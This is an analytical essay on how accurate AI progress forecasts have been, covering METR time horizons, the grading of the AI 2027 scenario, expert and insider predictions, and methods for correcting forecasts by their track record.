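The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who uses the name ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, in either direction. A forecast that misses by less than one doubling may therefore not be wrong.

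The same proportional increase in AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, is harder from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Forecasters who expected the second tenfold rise to be as easy as the first should have overestimated progress. The second rise was still fast, so models improved more than the horizon alone suggests.

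### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate software engineering, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. The title refers to the year the team considered most likely, but their median dates were later.

The team later graded the scenario's predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each quantitative prediction, they compared the speed of actual progress with the speed in the scenario, and they estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast. The effect on the log error depends on how much growth the scenario predicted. If it predicted eightfold growth, or three doublings, progress at 65% of that pace would give only about two doublings and a log error of about −1.

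The largest errors were overestimates. AI 2027 predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. The AI 2027 team concluded that AI had sped up the laboratories' research less than the scenario assumed. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, was slightly higher than the scenario predicted.

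The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. The team averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and these would otherwise have dominated the average. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time-horizon prediction scores 0.66 against the team's published graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 against the model behind the graph, where 1 means the horizon grew as fast as predicted.

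In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the increase may come from dropping older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been far behind. They named public interest in AI as their biggest error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they thought AI had become much more prominent.

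Three months later the assessment reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. However, the result rests on one estimate, with a wide range, for one company, and METR had to publish its study heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check it.

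The team pushed its forecast dates back during 2025. Then in April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a laboratory would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. By November all the forecasters thought that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

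### Insiders and outsiders

By April 2025, when AI 2027 appeared, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, would arrive within five years. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of such predictions. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

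Nobody can score these dates yet, and they refer to slightly different events. The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panellists must also agree that it exists, so the date depends on the panel's opinion as well as on the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first results, *Introducing LEAP*, because of how it had framed the answers to a question of this type.

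Some insiders' predictions can soon be checked. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is only a few months away. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance at around 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* and complained that the prediction was too loosely worded.

OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That would make the forecast accurate to within weeks, but OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and controlled much of the work. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is a harder test.

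Former insiders have a mixed record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that openly available models would fade.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, most of them for the following year. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Most of its forecasts predict that something will happen, so many of the misses are probably overestimates, as with those on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list.

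Where specialists and generalists answered the same question, specialists had no consistent advantage. Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH scores more accurately than Steinhardt, the two groups in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate, and the superforecasters' date for an eight-hour horizon was two years nearer the likely outcome than the experts'. In 2025, however, the experts expected AI to matter more in the long term. On a ten-point scale of a technology's impact, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, they expected AI to reach 7.9 by 2040, while superforecasters expected 7.5. Nine months later, the experts' average was 8.1 and the superforecasters' was 7.9.

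### Tests and jobs

AI can master a benchmark long before it can do the job the benchmark resembles. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times faster and does not help with the other half. The work then takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 55% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. A forecaster could correctly predict the tenfold improvement but, by applying it to the whole job, overestimate the speed-up by a factor of more than five.

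In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools with open-source developers, and tasks took longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Both the developers and outside experts had expected the tools to save time.

METR announced new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, developers were now working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR believes this estimate is too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. The forecasters of 2025 may therefore have been early, like the analysts who predicted location-based phone services ten years too soon.

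Insiders give much higher figures. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead suspect that employees overestimate the benefit, but note that a constant bias would not explain such a rapid increase. The staff's figure could also be consistent with METR's much lower estimate for research progress as a whole. If coding were 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before, a fourfold speed-up in coding would make the work as a whole 1.7 times as fast.

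Naam compared benchmark-based time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. For the same models, the 80% horizon on benchmarks was 33 times as long as in daily work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. The AI 2027 scenario's horizon was more than 110 times as long as either company's. A manager who used the benchmark horizon to decide how long a task to give an AI would have a log error of about −5.

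The comparison is harsher than it looks, because some tasks that employees attempt may be impossible for anyone, whereas a benchmark contains mostly tasks that people have completed. Anthropic's models may also be ahead of those Naam studied. But neither difference would easily explain the whole factor of 33.

The gap varies greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

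Automatic checking probably explains some of this difference. When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers can train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success. This is harder for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who relied on the time horizon alone would have expected models to do far better on both tasks.

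## How much weight AI forecasts deserve

People who expect AI to keep advancing quickly often point out that insiders underestimated mobile phones and mobile data while both were growing exponentially. They argue that AI is also growing exponentially, so AI insiders are probably too cautious and we should raise their forecasts.

In September 2025, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI slowdown to the early reactions to COVID-19, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. Politicians and journalists had lagged behind a trend that already made the scale of the pandemic obvious. In his account, the cautious people are mostly outsiders, and the advice is to trust the trend, whoever reports it.

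### Do past underestimates carry over to AI?

The evidence that insiders make large errors is stronger than the evidence that they err in one direction. Suppliers and operators forecast far too few mobile subscribers in the 1990s, and OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly forecast too little revenue. But UUNET executives overestimated growth when they said that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days, and AT&T overestimated demand when it backed the Picturephone. The famous underestimates also concern technologies that succeeded, and looking only at successes makes even unbiased forecasters seem too cautious.

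Whether AI is growing exponentially depends on what is measured. Computing power has had the steadiest trend since its growth slowed after 2023, and AI companies sign contracts for it years in advance. Revenue has been much less regular, surging and stalling at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for long, because they stop at 100%.

Defenders of the argument reply that critics have announced the end of these trends before. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues that each apparent ceiling on AI has so far moved. For example, AI Productivity's summary of the argument says that when training text became scarce, developers turned to examples generated by existing models. Suleyman accepts that energy costs and hard reasoning problems are real constraints. This history is a good reason to doubt claims that progress is about to stop, but a weaker reason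 to think it will continue, since every technology that is still growing has outlasted all earlier predictions of its end.

Even if AI use keeps growing exponentially, industry insiders may not be underestimating it. All five of the 1995 forecasts of mobile subscribers assumed that growth would soon slow, and a correction for that mistake only suits forecasters who make it. Suppose that AI use has been tripling every year and continues to do so, growing 27-fold in three years. Multiplying by 2.7 would correct a cautious insider's forecast of tenfold growth. If a bolder insider already forecasts 27-fold growth, the same correction would raise the forecast to 73-fold, which would require use to more than quadruple every year.

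AI laboratories' revenue forecasts have mostly been cautious, but their chief executives expect AGI far earlier than most other experts do. A correction that improves a company's revenue forecasts may therefore make its AGI date less accurate.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known opposing view appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the Internet, which also transformed society. They separate invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (people's decisions to use the products) and diffusion (the technology's spread through the economy as organisations change how they work). Because each stage has its own speed limit, they expect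 the transformative effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities, which makes the forecast hard to score. Some readers accepted the thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned these readers that they might not have understood it, because the thesis does not depend on models improving slowly.

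Narayanan notes in his World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Using the share of users to measure how much work AI does would give a figure 11 to 80 times too high, a log error of −3.5 to −6.3.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) restated the position he shares with Kapoor. He said that their framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress. But he added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

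In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to test claims about recursive self-improvement. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This result is compatible with OpenAI's announcement of an automated "research intern", which only has to handle well-defined tasks.

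Their example of a bottleneck is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to check that drugs are safe. A forecaster who knew exactly how many promising drugs AI would find in 2028 could still be wrong by a factor of ten about how many patients take one in 2030.

Critics of this view think that sufficiently capable AI could get around the bottlenecks. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, because then no jobs would remain for people. The blogger argues that developers could build such AI by paying people to record themselves doing each task and training models on the recordings. Even if this works, we would still not know how fast employers, regulators and customers would switch to AI.

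Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the assumptions behind the slow view and whether developers can build AGI in an "ivory tower". Slow adoption also delays capability if AI can learn some skills only from real-world use, but if AI can learn everything in a laboratory, capability can advance quickly while adoption lags.

So far, AI has spread quickly by some measures, such as the number of ChatGPT users and the AI laboratories' revenue. But Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks society resists change more than it used to. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology), finds the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring. These are impressions, but they are compatible with fast revenue growth, because revenue can grow quickly from a small base while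 most work stays the same. A forecaster could therefore be right to trust the trend in capability and still expect its economic effects far too early.

### Correcting a forecast by its track record

If a forecaster has a record, or similar forecasters do, the record can correct a new forecast. Let m be the average of n past log errors and s their standard deviation. For a new forecast F, the corrected centre and typical error, both in doublings, are

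centre = log₂F + m

typical error = s × √(1 + 1/n)

The average error, m, shifts the forecast, and the spread of the errors, s, widens its range. The 1/n term accounts for the uncertainty in m, which is estimated from only a few errors and has a standard error of s/√n.

Four of the mobile-data forecasts serve as an example. Their log errors were about +2.3 for the low estimates sent to ITU in 2005, +2.3 for the UMTS Forum's 2011 forecast, +1.0 for Ericsson's 2017 forecast, and −1.6 for the Chinese estimate of 2015, including machines. The mean is +1.0, the standard deviation 1.8 and the standard error 0.9.

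The mean of the four errors is barely more than one standard error from zero. If forecasters had no bias, four errors with this spread would have a mean at least this far from zero more than a third of the time. It would take about 14 independent forecasts with the same mean error and spread to put the mean two standard errors from zero. The evidence for a wider range is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a higher central estimate.

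The four forecasts are also a small, hand-picked sample. They are related, since all concern one industry and three missed the same growth in smartphone traffic. The table of mobile forecasts includes four other traffic forecasts, three from Cisco and one from the analyst Keith Mallinson, all slightly too high. Adding them lowers the mean to +0.3, but the standard deviation is still 1.4.

The horizons also differ, from five to 15 years. Dividing each error by its horizon gives a mean of +0.16 a year with a standard deviation of 0.24. The table applies the three versions to a forecast of eightfold growth in five years. The range extends one typical error on either side of the centre and would contain roughly 60% of outcomes if errors follow a normal curve.

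| Record used | Shift | Corrected centre | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four forecasts | +1.0 | 16-fold | 4- to 67-fold |
| Four forecasts, errors per year | +0.8 | 14-fold | 6- to 35-fold |
| Eight forecasts | +0.3 | 10-fold | 3- to 28-fold |

For a two-year forecast, the per-year version would raise the central estimate by only about 25%, while the first version would still double it. Errors from long forecasts shouldn't be used to correct short ones without this per-year adjustment.

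The corrected forecast is then one of several to average. If two forecasts have centres f₁ and f₂ (in doublings) and variances v₁ and v₂ (the squares of their typical errors), the best weights are in inverse proportion to the variances:

combined centre = (f₁/v₁ + f₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

combined variance = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Suppose the insider's corrected forecast is 16-fold growth, with a typical error of 2.1 doublings, and a forecast from a steady trend is fourfold growth, with a typical error of one doubling. The insider's forecast gets 19% of the weight and the trend forecast 81%. The combined forecast is 5.2-fold growth, with a typical error of 0.9 doublings. Without the correction, the insider's forecast would be eightfold and the combined forecast 4.6-fold, so the uncertain upward correction makes little difference once a better forecast is available.

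These formulas assume that the two forecasts' errors are independent. Forecasters often read the same data and each other's work, so they tend to be wrong together, and five analysts who agree may be little more informative than one. When errors are correlated, the less accurate forecast deserves less weight than the formulas give it, and none once the correlation reaches the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, about 0.5 here.

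### Reference class forecasting

Planners of railways and roads already correct forecasts in this way. The method, reference class forecasting, developed from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The planner finds similar past projects, determines the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it.

Kahneman described a team writing a school curriculum in Israel that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in the field, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

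*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual first-year traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Excluding two German outliers, rail lines carried on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast (a log error of about −1.0). Road traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast (+0.1), with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points.

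Rail planners therefore need to lower their forecasts substantially. Their average error is about nine standard errors from zero, and managers or researchers named deliberately slanted forecasts as a cause of the error in a quarter of rail projects but no road projects. Rail projects compete for grants, which rewards high forecasts. Road planners, like forecasters of mobile data, mainly need a wider range.

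Errors in cost and demand forecasts can also compound. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* reports an average cost overrun of 44.7% for rail. A line with that overrun and half the expected passengers would cost about three times as much per passenger as planned.

Replacing a planner's estimate with the average for similar projects is too strong a correction if the planner knows something relevant about the project. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, start from the average and add the difference between the planner's estimate and the average, multiplied by the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If the planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar ones cost $7 billion on average and the correlation is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. If the correlation were zero,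 the corrected estimate would be the average. In the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), Flyvbjerg argues that an unbiased estimate from inside a project should either match the forecast based on similar projects or come with clear evidence for the difference.

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) requires a similar correction. Officials must measure the average error in past forecasts, then raise estimated costs and durations and lower estimated benefits accordingly. Officials without such data can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which start at 24% of capital cost for standard buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment, software and "leading edge" projects. They then reduce the adjustment as they deal with specific risks. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million project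 gets an extra £66 million. Officials then spend £10 million to remove a £30 million risk, which raises the cost to £110 million and cuts the adjustment to £36 million.

The Treasury's rule assumes that planners are too optimistic, so it would lower a forecast of demand for computing power, although the study behind its percentages found too little data to recommend a figure for benefits that fall short. The history of mobile phones would instead justify raising the forecast. The direction of the correction for AI therefore depends on the reference class, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that a suitable one is hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. A three-year forecast of tenfold growth would rise to about 15- to 19-fold if corrected using the 1995 forecasts of mobile subscribers, and fall to almost nothing if corrected using picturephones.

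A forecasting record can also go out of date. After the oil crises of the 1970s, Danish road planners assumed that the fall in traffic would last. Traffic then boomed, and the average error of their forecasts grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade. Using the earlier errors to correct the later forecasts would have been useless. The safest reference class for an AI forecast is therefore a set of recent forecasts of the same quantity over a similar horizon, even if the set is small.

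### How much an insider's number earns

**Capacity needed next year.** Insiders deserve most of the weight here because they can see their orders and waiting customers, and they set the budget. Combined spending by Amazon, Google and Meta was 23% above their first guidance in 2025 and is heading for 11% above it in 2026, so raising such guidance by 10–25% is reasonable. Averaging the result with a forecast that repeats last year's growth also helps, though that forecast works well only until growth changes direction. It also matters whether a figure is a forecast or a planning figure. Insiders' dates for the end of a shortage deserve much less weight, because Microsoft's have all been too early.

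**Revenue in two years.** OpenAI and Anthropic have made five one-year revenue forecasts with known or nearly known outcomes, counting only Anthropic's base case for 2025. The average log error is +0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.3, so the evidence for an upward shift is stronger than it was for mobile data. OpenAI's two-year forecasts had errors of +1.9 and +1.6, about twice as large. But these are the two most successful labs, and both slowed in the autumn of 2026. Raising forecasts by half the average error would be a sensible compromise. A two-year forecast of $100 billion then becomes about $170 billion, with a typical range of $70–410 billion. An insider's forecast is a good starting point, but only with a range that wide.

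**Benchmark scores.** For four of the benchmarks in the late-2024 survey, the median forecast's errors in the odds of success average +0.4, with a standard deviation of 1.0. This doesn't justify shifting forecasts up or down, but it does justify a wide range. A one-year forecast of 80% should run from about 65% to 90%. AI specialists have been no more accurate than good generalist forecasters, so the two groups' forecasts deserve about equal weight. But an insider who has seen an unreleased model's results deserves nearly all the weight. Forecasts of METR's time horizon need a still wider range, because some proved too low by a factor of four or more within months.

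People at AI laboratories know what their models can do, but much less about how a hospital or an insurance company will reorganise its work around them. Randomised trials, hours of use and success rates on real tasks are better evidence, and they have given much lower figures than benchmarks have. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported concerns coding, at a company with unusual access to the models and strong reasons to use them. An insider's forecast of how far AI will automate a whole occupation should therefore count for no more than that of an employer or economist with the same data, unless the insider can point to customers who have handed the work over to AI and kept it that way for a year.

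**Dates for general AI.** Nobody has a track record of predicting general AI, so the formulas can't supply a weight. The predictions laboratory heads made in 2025 pointed to 2030 at the latest, and the expert panel's median is 2050. From the end of 2026, the midpoint between those years on a log scale is about 2035, but weighting them equally only reflects our ignorance about which is more reliable. There are reasons to discount both. Executives who raise money benefit from early dates, and the expert panel's forecasts of the time horizon were out of date within weeks. An executive's date is good evidence that the laboratory is planning for rapid progress, but it isn't a reliable estimate of when general AI will arrive. Predictions with near deadlines, such as Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027 and OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028, are more useful because they will start to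 give these insiders a track record.
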